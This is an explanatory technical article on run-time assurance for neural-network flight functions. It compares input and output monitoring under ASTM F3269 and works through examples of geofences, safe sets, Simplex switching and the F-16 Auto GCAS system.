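# Monitoring inputs or outputs in run-time assurance of learned flight functions

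## Learned flight functions and the switch to a backup controller

A learned flight function is aircraft software whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists uses that aviation researchers have explored, including spotting debris on a runway, steering along a taxiway, landing by camera, inner-loop flight control and collision avoidance. The paper analyses only networks whose weights stay fixed in flight, and networks that keep learning in flight are even harder to assure.

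Run-time assurance (RTA) is a way of flying a learned flight function without first proving it safe. The aircraft also carries a monitor and a simpler backup controller, both assured by conventional means, and the monitor hands control to the backup when it detects trouble. Designers have to choose whether the monitor checks the learned function's inputs, for data unlike those in the training set, or its outputs, which include the commands and the resulting flight path.

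### Why conventional software evidence fails

Developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a standard that sets objectives for how they specify, write and test code. A safety assessment of the whole system gives each item of software a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how many of the objectives apply, and the demands are strictest at level A. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains that developers in commercial aviation must show that safety holds under any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours. No test programme flies a billion hours, so most of the evidence has to come from the way engineers built and checked the software.

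Much of that evidence is traceability. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarises DO-178C as requiring developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. This shows that the program does everything required and contains nothing extra. For example, if a line of code turns the aircraft 200 metres short of a boundary, an auditor can ask for the requirement behind it and get it. A neural network has no such line, because its source code is a general routine for multiplying and adding, and its behaviour is determined by weights that no human chose or can interpret. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, says that assurance means showing both that a system works and that it does nothing unexpected, and that the usual tools cannot yet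 show the latter for a learned function.

Testing does not close the gap. DO-178C requires developers to measure how much of the code's structure their requirements-based tests exercise, because code those tests miss may do something the requirements don't call for. Each branch in conventional code needs a test, but a typical network runs the same arithmetic for every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that a single randomly chosen test input reached 100% code coverage, so a developer can meet the coverage objective and learn almost nothing from it.

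Conventional assurance can work for trained networks at the lower levels. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as a set of low-level software requirements. DO-178C imposes no objectives on low-level requirements at level D, so the traceability problem does not arise there. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the approach to level C for a network that reads airport signs. Of the 23 objectives in that analysis, the developers met 14 directly and covered 4, on testing executable code, by testing the network model instead. They justified the remaining 5 by architectural mitigation, which relies on the design of the system around the network. Conventional assurance therefore depended partly on architecture at level C, and neither analysis covers levels A and B.

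A standard written for machine learning may eventually help. EUROCAE and SAE International, the European and American bodies that write much of the industry's guidance, have been developing one together, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

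### The Simplex architecture at a geofence

All of the evidence above belongs to design-time assurance, in which engineers assess the risk of each component's failure and show before flight that the component is good enough. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative or an addition. It calls the learned function a "Complex Function", its term for any function that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance practice, and the backup controller a "Recovery Function".

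The basic pattern is the Simplex architecture. For example, an uncrewed fixed-wing aircraft might survey farmland inside a geofence, a boundary on the map that it must not cross, while a neural network steers it by turning position, attitude and speed into velocity commands. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) describes a similar task, in which networks give velocity commands to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft near geofences after training on 300-second simulated flights from ten random safe starting states.

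In Simplex terms, the network is the primary controller, and it proposes a command at each control step. The backup controller, a short and fully verified program, computes its own command at the same time, so a usable one is always ready. For this aircraft, the backup might turn away from the fence and then circle, since Hobbs and colleagues note that fixed-wing aircraft can use loiter circles as a safe place to end a recovery. The monitor compares the aircraft's position and velocity, and perhaps the network's proposed command, with the fence. A switch then passes the network's command to the aircraft if the check succeeds, or the backup's if it fails.

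The check has to fail early because a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. Suppose the aircraft flies straight at the fence at 25 metres per second, and the backup controller responds with a level turn at 30 degrees of bank. The turn's radius is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and φ the bank angle. Here the radius is about 110 metres, so the aircraft needs at least that much room ahead of it when the turn begins, plus an allowance for wind and the time it takes to roll into the bank. Each second between the first bad command and the turn uses up another 25 metres. Designers therefore set the monitor's trigger threshold well inside the fence.

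The monitor can make two kinds of error. In a missed detection, the network heads for the fence and the monitor reports it too late or never. In a false switch, the backup takes over although the network was flying safely. A false switch may end the flight, even though the backup is safe by design. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that revised the standard, report that the German Aerospace Center's study of low-altitude cargo drones, ALAADy, uses an RTA geofence in which a violation triggers flight termination. Designers must also decide when the primary controller gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the backup keeps control until some release condition holds, and unlatched if control returns as soon as the violation clears. An unlatched system near its threshold may switch back and forth between the two controllers.

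Simplex is one form of RTA. Other designs leave the primary controller in place and change its command by the smallest amount that keeps the aircraft safe. Hobbs and colleagues stress that in either form, the safety argument does not depend on what is inside the primary controller, so developers can retrain the network or replace it with a larger one without having to verify the safety mechanism again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, where the learned function provides the skill but can control the aircraft only while the monitored safety conditions hold.

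Run-time assurance moves the burden of proof to the monitor, the switch and the backup. Nagarajan and colleagues state that if the learned function performs a task that calls for level A, the components that bound it must also reach level A. The backup may perform less well than the network, but it must be safe everywhere the network operates. This is practical only if the monitor and backup are much simpler than the learned function. Whether engineers can always find ones that simple is an open problem, according to Cofer. A geofence is about the easiest case, because its rule fits in one sentence and an aircraft can check it with a position, a velocity and a map.

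### From controller upgrades to an aviation standard

The idea predates the current interest in neural networks. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the term "simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control software safely while the system runs. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) also recounts that the original purpose was to let engineers try a new, complex controller on a safety-critical system with an older, trusted one as a backup. Sha applied the scheme to aerospace in 2001, with the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". In 2013 Clark and colleagues, in a study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, named it run-time assurance and set out the mathematics for computing the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

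ASTM turned the scheme into an industry standard four years later. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (F3269-17, 2017), covered the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft. The 2021 edition, which ASTM lists as the active version, dropped "flight" and "unmanned" from the title. It is still written mainly for uncrewed aircraft but allows for use on crewed aircraft and ground systems.

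An RTA system saved a pilot in May 2016, when a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun to fit less than two years before, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unassured primary controller was the student pilot. The rescue is good evidence that a monitor on the aircraft's state, backed by a simple manoeuvre, can work in service. It is weaker evidence for learned functions, because their mistakes may have nothing to do with how close the aircraft is to the ground.

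### Where a monitor can look

Cofer lists four places for a monitor. A monitor on the learned function's inputs detects regions where the function performs poorly or reacts badly to small changes. One on its internal state looks for patterns of network activity that go along with low confidence or poor answers. One on its outputs checks whether they violate fixed bounds or contradict one another. A monitor on the state of the whole system checks the safety property itself, such as the geofence, the flight envelope or the aircraft's position on the runway.

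On the survey aircraft, an input monitor might flag sensor readings unlike any in the training flights. A monitor on internal state would observe the network's layers. An output monitor would reject a velocity command that is too large for the airframe or points across the fence. A monitor on the aircraft's state would track its distance to the fence and its closing speed, regardless of what the network commands.

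Inputs, outputs and aircraft state are all visible from outside the network, so a scheme that treats the network as a closed box can monitor any of them. The choice that matters for certification is between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs or aircraft state. Here "output monitor" covers both of the latter, since both check what the learned function does, regardless of how familiar its data are. An input monitor can react before the network has done anything wrong, but it can also react to unfamiliar data that would not have led to an unsafe command, and it can miss an unsafe command that results from familiar data.

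### Controllers and perception functions

The comparison depends on what the learned function produces. A learned controller produces commands. Examples are the steering network on the survey aircraft and the learned function in the collision-avoidance project that Cofer describes, which issues a manoeuvre as five waypoints and has a baseline avoidance function as backup. A learned perception function produces an estimate, such as the aircraft's distance from a runway centreline, and other software acts on it. Writers do not always distinguish between the two. Zheng and colleagues use "controller" for the whole chain from camera to actuator, while *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) separates Simplex designs that protect the control layer from those that protect perception.

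An output monitor for a controller can use physics to calculate where a command leads, given the aircraft's position and speed from assured sensors. It doesn't have to assess whether the command was well chosen. An estimate gives the monitor much less information to check. If a network places the aircraft one metre left of the centreline when it is really six metres right, the estimate still passes a check for plausible values. To catch the error, the monitor needs a second source for the same quantity.

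Cofer describes a Collins demonstration in which a network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images, and the steering follows that estimate. Three conventional monitors estimate the same offset independently, from satellite navigation, classical image processing and inertial sensors, and a selector uses whichever monitor has the highest confidence at the moment. The system can then slow or halt the aircraft. A further monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, so that the aircraft can resume after a temporary slowdown or stop. To provoke failures, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to maintain safety. The presentation shows individual runs and gives no failure rates, so it illustrates the design more than it measures its performance.

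The second source must also be independent of the network. If the survey aircraft loses satellite navigation and a network estimates its position from camera images instead, a 100-metre error in that estimate shifts the fence by 100 metres for both the steering and the geofence monitor. The monitor then reports a safe distance while the aircraft crosses the fence. A check on the camera images may be the only warning in that case. If the controller is learned but the position is assured, the output monitor can work without an image check.

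A designer who wants to fly a learned function under a monitor has to settle two questions with the certification authority. The first is whether an input monitor or an output monitor gives the stronger argument, for that kind of function, that the aircraft will stay within its limits. The second is how soon after the first unsafe output the backup controller's commands must move the aircraft to keep it within those limits.

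## What ASTM F3269 requires of monitors, and what it says about inputs

F3269-21 gives the designer and the certification authority a common list of components and requirements. It is an architecture standard, so an aircraft does not comply with it directly. Under the standard, the designer derives requirements for the RTA system from the text, writes them into the specification of the "Larger System", and verifies the design against that specification. The "Larger System" is whatever contains the RTA system, either a whole aircraft or a single subsystem.

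ASTM F3269 uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for best practices and "may" for options. The Safety Monitor shall detect behaviour that will take the larger system out of its safe state, so a missed detection breaches a requirement. Keeping false switches to an acceptable rate, which the designer chooses, is only a best practice.

### Four assured components

Four components surround the learned function: the Input Manager, the Safety Monitor, the RTA Switch and the Recovery Function, which is the backup controller. The designer must develop each to the assurance level that the safety assessment requires.

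The Input Manager passes data from the rest of the aircraft to the other RTA components. It conditions data from unassured sources by dropping or marking values that are out of range, are not numbers or break the message format. It also checks all data for dynamic consistency by comparing independently measured quantities with a known model of how they should behave. On the survey aircraft, for example, a 500-metre jump in satellite position within a tenth of a second is inconsistent with an airspeed of 25 metres per second. ASTM's example of dynamic consistency, a magnetometer heading that must lie between 0 and 360 degrees, is really a range check. The Input Manager must also attach quality figures, such as accuracy and latency, to everything it passes on. A fence monitor could use the accuracy figure to widen its margin when the position estimate gets worse.

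The Safety Monitor commands the switch from the learned function to a backup when the trigger threshold is exceeded. If several backups are available, the monitor needs a priority scheme, and ASTM suggests choosing the backup with the lowest-risk outcome. The monitor must also support switching between backups and returning to the learned function.

The RTA Switch acts only on commands from the Safety Monitor. Exactly one function must supply the output at all times, so the aircraft never receives two competing commands or none. The designer must also prevent harmful transients, such as a sudden jump in bank angle, when the source changes.

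The backup controller must have an output ready when it is selected and must keep the RTA output within the predefined bounds. It may use only assured data from the Input Manager. The survey aircraft's backup could therefore steer by a network's camera-based position estimate only if the Input Manager could turn that estimate into assured data, for example by checking it against an independent source.

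### Bounds, threshold and four scenarios

The predefined bounds are the limits that keep the larger system in a safe state, and the RTA system is considered to have failed if any of them is violated. The trigger threshold lies inside these bounds. ASTM calls the space within the threshold the nominal region and the space between the threshold and the bounds the recovery region. In the survey aircraft example, the geofence is the bound and the threshold is a line 200 metres inside it.

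Every scenario starts in the nominal region with the network in control. In scenario a, the aircraft never crosses the 200-metre line and the network flies throughout. In scenario b, the aircraft crosses the line, the backup turns it away, and the network regains control once its commands and the aircraft are within the threshold again. ASTM advises designers to prevent frequent switching between the network and the backup, which it calls chattering.

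In scenario c, the backup cannot bring the aircraft back across the line, or the network keeps outputting a course towards the fence. The backup stays in control and keeps the aircraft circling in the recovery region. The RTA system has worked as intended, even if the survey has to end.

In scenario d, the backup takes over and the aircraft crosses the fence anyway. In still air, the level turn at 30 degrees of bank needs about 110 metres. If a wind of 15 metres per second blows towards the fence, the aircraft has to turn through about 127 degrees before it stops approaching the fence, which takes nearly ten seconds and about 235 metres. The backup flies the turn as designed, so the fault lies with the designer, who set the threshold too close to the fence for that wind.

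A threshold that changed with the wind would have avoided the failure. ASTM allows static or dynamic limits, but warns that dynamic ones must be continually recomputed, may be imprecise and may need an extra margin. The designer must also allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and appendix X5 gives an example.

ASTM describes the four scenarios in terms of the RTA output, although the aircraft crosses the fence. The requirement on setting the threshold applies to the RTA output, the larger system's behaviour, or both, so it also covers the aircraft.

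### RTA coverage

All four scenarios take for granted that a working monitor and a working backup exist wherever the aircraft happens to be. The designer has to show where this is true. ASTM sets out a procedure that begins with D_LS, the set of all operating points that the larger system can reach, whether in normal operation or otherwise. For each backup controller i, the designer computes D_RFi, the points at which that backup can keep the larger system safe or restore the function. For each monitor j, the designer computes D_Mj, the points at which that monitor can detect misbehaviour. RTA coverage is then

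D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

The RTA system may operate only at points that belong to at least one backup's set and at least one monitor's set.

Suppose the survey aircraft flies between 10 and 120 metres above the ground and the only hazard is crossing the fence. One backup turns the aircraft away from the fence and needs at least 50 metres of height to clear trees and buildings. The other stops the motor and lands straight ahead, but the aircraft stops short of the fence only if it starts at 30 metres or lower. One fence monitor uses satellite positions, which trees and hills make unreliable below 40 metres. The other uses radio beacons on the ground and works from 10 to 60 metres.

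| Height above ground | Monitors | Backups | Within RTA coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30 m | Beacon | Landing | Yes |
| 30–40 m | Beacon | None | No |
| 40–50 m | Beacon and satellite | None | No |
| 50–60 m | Beacon and satellite | Turn | Yes |
| 60–120 m | Satellite | Turn | Yes |

The monitors cover every height, but the aircraft still has a gap in coverage between 30 and 50 metres. At 45 metres, two monitors would report that the network was heading for the fence, but neither backup could respond safely. The coverage is in two separate pieces, which ASTM notes is possible, so the network may not be in control while the aircraft climbs from one to the other. Nagarajan and colleagues say the designer can either develop new monitors or backups for the gap or prohibit operation there, though only a new backup would close this gap.

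The equation has a weakness when there is more than one hazard, because it pools all the monitors before comparing them with the backups. It does not check that the monitor and the backup at a given point address the same hazard. If the beacon monitor watched for low height instead of the fence, a careless designer could still count 10 to 30 metres as covered. Nagarajan and colleagues set a stricter condition, that every point must have a monitor that can trigger a "suitable" backup. It is safer to compute coverage separately for each hazard.

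A monitor's points count only if detection there "can be design-time assured", in ASTM's words. The designer needs evidence before the flight that the monitor will detect the misbehaviour, and good performance in trials may not be enough. For the satellite fence monitor, the evidence is a geometric calculation plus the known accuracy of the receiver. If the designer replaced the beacon monitor with a novelty detector on the network's camera images, claiming the heights from 10 to 30 metres would require more evidence. The designer would have to show that whenever the network steers at the fence at those heights, the images are unfamiliar enough to trigger the detector. The claim would fail if the network also steered at the fence over familiar fields.

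### The learned function's input is not on the list

Under requirement SM-003, the Safety Monitor must continuously evaluate the larger system's behaviour by monitoring the learned function's output, the RTA output, the larger system's behaviour, or any combination of these. The RTA output is the command that leaves the switch, which is the network's in normal flight and the backup's after the system switches over. The list does not include the learned function's input or internal state, so an RTA system whose only monitor was a novelty detector would not meet SM-003, however well the detector worked.

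The Input Manager checks data for the Safety Monitor and the backup controller. None of the eight interfaces ASTM names in the architecture carries data from the Input Manager to the learned function, so the network on the survey aircraft may read a camera feed that the Input Manager never receives. A sentence in the first edition explicitly allowed the complex function to take data from unassured sensors, which the architecture diagram left out. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, shows that this sentence was deleted.

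The Input Manager receives one signal from the learned function, its output. When the Safety Monitor checks the function's commands directly, they pass through the Input Manager first, because no RTA component may use raw unassured data. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the working group was still debating this route while ASTM members voted on the draft. The published edition includes it.

The Input Manager would not detect novel images even if the network's camera images passed through it. The Collins team gave afternoon images to a taxiing network trained on morning images. Such afternoon images have the correct format and valid pixel values, arrive on time, and change from frame to frame as expected from the aircraft's motion, so they would pass every check the standard requires. The problem is their distance from the training data, which the standard does not require the Input Manager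 to measure.

Whether a signal counts as an input or an output also depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the RTA system. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the architecture can bound a sensor-fusion algorithm or an actuation system as well as a flight controller. If a network estimates position from camera images and conventional software steers by the estimate, the designer can treat the network alone as the complex function. The camera images are inputs under any choice of boundary. The estimate is then the learned function's output, and comparing it with satellite navigation satisfies SM-003, even though it is also an input to the steering software.

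### Room for an input monitor

SM-003 sets a minimum and does not forbid additional monitoring. ASTM allows the Safety Monitor to contain several monitoring subfunctions, which may use "functionally dissimilar methods and input parameters", to extend coverage or reach the required level of assurance. These "input parameters" are the monitor's own inputs, so the phrase does not add the learned function's input to the list. But a designer could fairly read it as permission to supplement a fence monitor that satisfies SM-003 with a novelty detector that checks the camera images and provides an additional warning.

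A detector that is a subfunction is part of the Safety Monitor, so the designer has to assure it to the level that applies to the whole monitor. If the detector is itself a trained network, the designer has to assure a trained network, which run-time assurance was meant to avoid. The designer could instead put an unassured detector inside the complex function, since ASTM lets that term cover any combination of software and hardware. The detector could then slow the survey or request a new route, but it would contribute nothing to RTA coverage.

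A Safety Monitor with more than one subfunction also needs an arbitrator, which evaluates each recommendation and selects the backup, so that the switch receives a single order. Suppose haze makes the camera images unfamiliar while the aircraft flies level, 800 metres from the fence. The novelty detector recommends switching to the backup and the fence monitor does not. If the arbitrator switches whenever either of them recommends it, it will pass on the false switches of both. If it switches only when both recommend it, the network will stay in control whenever either misses the danger, and the fence monitor can no longer trigger a switch by itself.

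ASTM mentions a priority selector as one kind of arbitrator and leaves the logic to the designer. Nagarajan and colleagues say arbitration needs more research. They also credit earlier work with shaping the requirements on multiple monitors. That work includes a risk-based arbitration scheme that Skoog, Hook and Ryan proposed in 2020, building on a NASA project.

The coverage rule also leaves room for monitoring inputs, though less than it seems to. The designer must ensure that the RTA system operates only within its coverage, and Nagarajan and colleagues let the designer describe the operating scope in any appropriate dimensions, giving field of view and sensor range as examples. If the backup controller needed good visibility, the designer would have to provide a way to check for it. But that check would be there to protect the backup, and would help the network only by coincidence. If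 the monitor and the backup work as well at night as during the day, night flying is within the coverage, even if the network was trained only on daylight images.

### What changed from the 2017 edition

The 2017 edition allowed less choice about what to monitor. According to ASTM's comparison, the safety monitor's "sole purpose" in that edition was to watch the aircraft's state relative to potential hazards and decide which function has control. The 2021 edition also lets the monitor watch the learned function's output and the RTA output, so it can reject a bad command before the aircraft responds. The Input Manager, which already integrated sensor data and monitored the state of the sensors, now also has to turn unassured data into data that the other components can rely on. Neither edition has it check the learned function's input.

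Other changes made the standard more general. "Pedigreed" components became "assured" ones, the "recovery control function" became the "Recovery Function", and references to the uncrewed aircraft became references to the larger system. The 2017 edition defined several kinds of delay but not coverage, and the 2021 edition replaced a timing diagram with one showing RTA coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues write that the revisers also wanted to give more guidance on monitor design and to state requirements in terms of performance, so that designers could meet them in different ways.

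The 2021 edition omits a useful piece of advice from the 2017 edition, that repeated recoveries in a single mission may be a sign that the complex function is performing improperly. The 2021 best practices cover false alarms and chattering, and they include not using run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function, but none involves treating frequent switches as evidence about the learned function.

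The 2021 edition also added worked examples. Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration, contributed Appendix X2, on a machine-learning autopilot. In the draft version, which Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the autopilot keeps learning in flight to improve its flying. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the RTA system intervenes and a recovery function takes over. The pilot is a second backup and can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke.

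The safety argument does not rest on the learned function, so it holds even though the autopilot's weights may change from one minute to the next. The example is less useful as a model for uncrewed aircraft such as the survey aircraft, which has nobody on board to take the yoke. A second example in the draft, from Suresh Kannan of Nodein Autonomy, also relies on a person, a safety pilot who is the catch-all backup for an experimental aircraft whose neural network adapts in flight. The trigger is an unsafe manoeuvre in the autopilot example and imminent impact in the ground-collision example of appendix X1. Both are output monitoring, in keeping with SM-003.

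ASTM does not appear to have begun another revision. In March 2026, *Subcommittee F38.01 on Airworthiness*, the ASTM page for the group responsible for the standard, listed proposed revisions to eight of its 17 active standards, but not to F3269-21. The subcommittee's four proposed new standards concern aircraft noise, the human factors of ground control stations, and two aspects of detecting and avoiding other aircraft. The contents list issued in May for the volume containing the standard still gives the 2021 edition (ASTM, 2026).

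## The case for monitoring outputs and aircraft state

An aircraft crosses a geofence or hits a hill because of where it is and how it is moving. If safety is a property of the aircraft's path, a monitor can check the path directly, without knowing why the learned function chose it or whether its inputs were familiar. Hobbs and colleagues give this argument in its most general form. Their monitor uses only the aircraft's state and the command that the primary controller proposes, so that controller can be a neural network, an optimiser or a human pilot.

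Under certain assumptions, the argument proves that the aircraft stays within its limits whatever commands the primary controller issues, even random ones. The proof depends on the difference between a state that breaks no limit and a state from which the backup controller can still keep the aircraft within its limits.

### Within the limits but beyond saving

Engineers describe the aircraft at any moment by its state x, a list of numbers such as position, velocity and bank angle. They write each limit as a function φᵢ(x) that is zero or positive as long as the aircraft respects the limit. For the survey aircraft's fence, the function is the distance to the fence, counted as negative on the far side. The constraint set contains every state that respects all the limits:

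C_A = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

A monitor that only checked this set would report trouble as the aircraft crossed the fence. One metre inside the fence and flying straight at it, the aircraft is still in the constraint set, but no controller can keep it there. The monitor therefore needs a smaller set, the safe set C_S, which the aircraft never leaves once the backup is flying. This property is forward invariance:

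if x(t₀) ∈ C_S, then x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the aircraft and its controller. A backup controller that banks more steeply needs less room to turn, so it gives the same aircraft a larger safe set.

The simplest example with inertia is the double integrator, which could be a car rolling towards a wall. Its position is x₁, its velocity is x₂, and the controller chooses an acceleration u between −1 and 1. The wall is at position 0 and the car approaches from the negative side, so the only limit is x₁ ≤ 0. Under full braking, a car at speed x₂ stops in a distance of x₂²/2, and it has −x₁ of room. While it approaches the wall, it is safe if

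h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0

If it is standing still or moving away, any position short of the wall is safe.

Suppose the car is 2 units from the wall at a speed of 3. It has not broken any limit, but h = 4 − 9 = −5. It needs 4.5 units to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 2.2 even if it brakes fully now. The highest safe speed at that distance is 2, because full braking from that speed stops the car exactly at the wall. This assumes that the brakes act at once, and any delay makes the safe set smaller.

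The function h also shows when the backup must act. As the car approaches, h changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u). Full braking makes this rate zero, so h stays constant until the car stops. Any weaker braking reduces h, and once h reaches zero, only full braking keeps the car in the safe set.

### A proof that leaves out the network

In Hobbs and colleagues' method, the monitor uses a model of the vehicle at every control step to calculate the state that the proposed command would produce one step later. The switch passes the command only if that state is in the safe set.

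Suppose the car is 2 units from the wall at a speed of 1.9, the control step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the network commands full acceleration. One step later the car would be 1.805 units away at a speed of 2, and h would be −0.39, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup applies the brakes. A command to hold speed would have left h at 0.01, and the monitor would have accepted it.

A short proof shows that a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there. If the monitor accepts a command, the next state is in the safe set, because the monitor has just checked it. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup acts, and the next state is in the safe set because the set is forward invariant under the backup. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

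The proof makes no assumption about the primary controller, so it still holds after the controller is retrained. A novelty detector depends on the controller because it measures distance from the controller's training data. A network trained on new data therefore needs a new detector and new evidence that the detector works.

### Computing the safe set before flight or on board

The double integrator's safe set fits in one formula, and so does the survey aircraft's in still air. Hobbs and colleagues work out the case of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and recovers by turning at a constant rate in one direction. Applied to the survey aircraft, whose level turn has a radius R of about 110 metres, their result is that the aircraft is safe at a distance d from a straight fence if

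d ≥ R(1 + sin θ)

Here θ is the heading, with 0 degrees pointing directly away from the fence and the backup's turn always increasing θ. An aircraft flying straight at the fence (180 degrees) needs 110 metres. One flying parallel to the fence needs no room if the turn leads away from the fence (270 degrees), but 220 metres if the turn first takes it towards the fence (90 degrees). An aircraft flying directly away still needs 110 metres, because the backup keeps turning and brings it back around. A second backup that turned the other way would remove the 220-metre requirement.

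Both of these safe sets are explicit, which means that engineers compute them before flight and the monitor only evaluates a formula, so the on-board computation is small and predictable. However, the formula is difficult to find. Hobbs and colleagues report that the usual methods do not scale well to complex systems with many state variables and may produce sets much smaller than the largest possible safe set.

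A small safe set causes false switches. In one of their examples, a weight on a damped spring must keep both its position and its speed between −1 and 1. A standard method gives the safe set 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² ≤ 1, an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. A weight at rest at position 0.95 is outside the ellipse, although the controller would bring it back towards the middle without breaking either limit.

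An implicit monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre on board instead of using the formula. At each step, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup took over, and it accepts the network's command only if that path stays within every limit. The simulation cannot run forever, so the path must end in a backup set, a small region that engineers have already proved safe. In the spring example, the ellipse can serve as the backup set. The monitor would simulate the weight's return from 0.95 and, because the path enters the ellipse without breaking a limit, leave the primary controller in charge.

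Implicit monitors are therefore less conservative, and they adapt more easily to a change in the aircraft or its surroundings because engineers only have to update the simulation. But the aircraft needs a computer fast enough to finish a simulation at every step. The monitor also checks only a finite number of points along the path, so the path could in principle break a limit between two of them. The longer the simulated manoeuvre, the more an error in the model or the starting state affects where it ends. A designer can shorten the simulation by finding a larger backup set before flight, as most implicit designs do.

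### Changing a command instead of replacing it

Both kinds of safe set also work without a switch. The form of RTA that adjusts the primary controller's command instead of replacing it is called an active set invariance filter. At every step it solves a small optimisation problem, which is to find the u closest to the proposed command such that

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h, so the condition allows h to fall quickly far inside the safe set but not at all at the boundary. For the double integrator, the condition becomes −2x₂(1 + u) + α(h) ≥ 0. The table compares a filter that uses α(h) = h with a Simplex switch that checks every 0.1 seconds. In each row, the car is 2 units from the wall and the network commands full acceleration, +1.

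| Speed | h | Command after the Simplex switch | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | +1 | +1 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | +1 | +0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | +1 | −0.42 |
| 1.9 | 0.39 | −1 | −0.90 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The Simplex switch leaves the network in control until late, then goes from full acceleration to full braking. The filter starts earlier and changes the command gradually, which avoids chattering and is easier on the actuators. Hobbs and colleagues ran both methods on the double integrator and found that the earlier start makes the filter slightly more conservative. A steeper α would make the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

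The filter is harder to design. The designer must show that an acceptable command exists at every state in the safe set, and should keep a backup controller in case the optimisation finds no solution. The designer also cannot use the distance to the wall alone as h. Its rate of change depends on the car's current speed, which the chosen acceleration has not yet changed, so the condition would not restrict u. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 allows for filters of this kind, while the 2017 edition was based on Simplex.

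### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), an implicit Simplex monitor, has the best service record for this approach. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says it relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain database. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, explains that the system continuously compares a predicted trajectory with a terrain profile built from the stored data. When the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain.

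The F-16 version has only this one recovery manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues list the advantages of a fixed manoeuvre: engineers can verify it in advance, the on-board computer has less to calculate, and pilots recognise it from their own training.

In the May 2016 recovery over Arizona, the other safeguards were too slow. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the unconscious student to recover as the student's aircraft passed 12,500 feet, then again at 11,000 and 9,000. An altitude warning sounded just above 11,000 feet. The student woke and started to pull up, but Thuloweit reports that Auto GCAS had already begun the recovery. In an account from Air Combat Command, the instructor says he could not tell at first whether the system or the student had saved the aircraft. He and his colleagues worked it out after the flight from the head-up display recording.

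The most recent count from Air Force authors, in Hobbs and Li (2023), *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin Israel, the manufacturer's local arm, gives the same figures in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*: "at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16 aircraft". The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The ground collisions that the system is meant to prevent account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. These counts include only successes, so calculating a rate of missed detections would also require the number of collisions that the system failed to prevent.

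The developers put much of their design effort into avoiding false switches. They ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To explain why interference mattered so much, Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

To decide when an intervention counts as a nuisance, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the recovery would just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less than 1.5 seconds remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the system has not interrupted anything the pilot meant to do.

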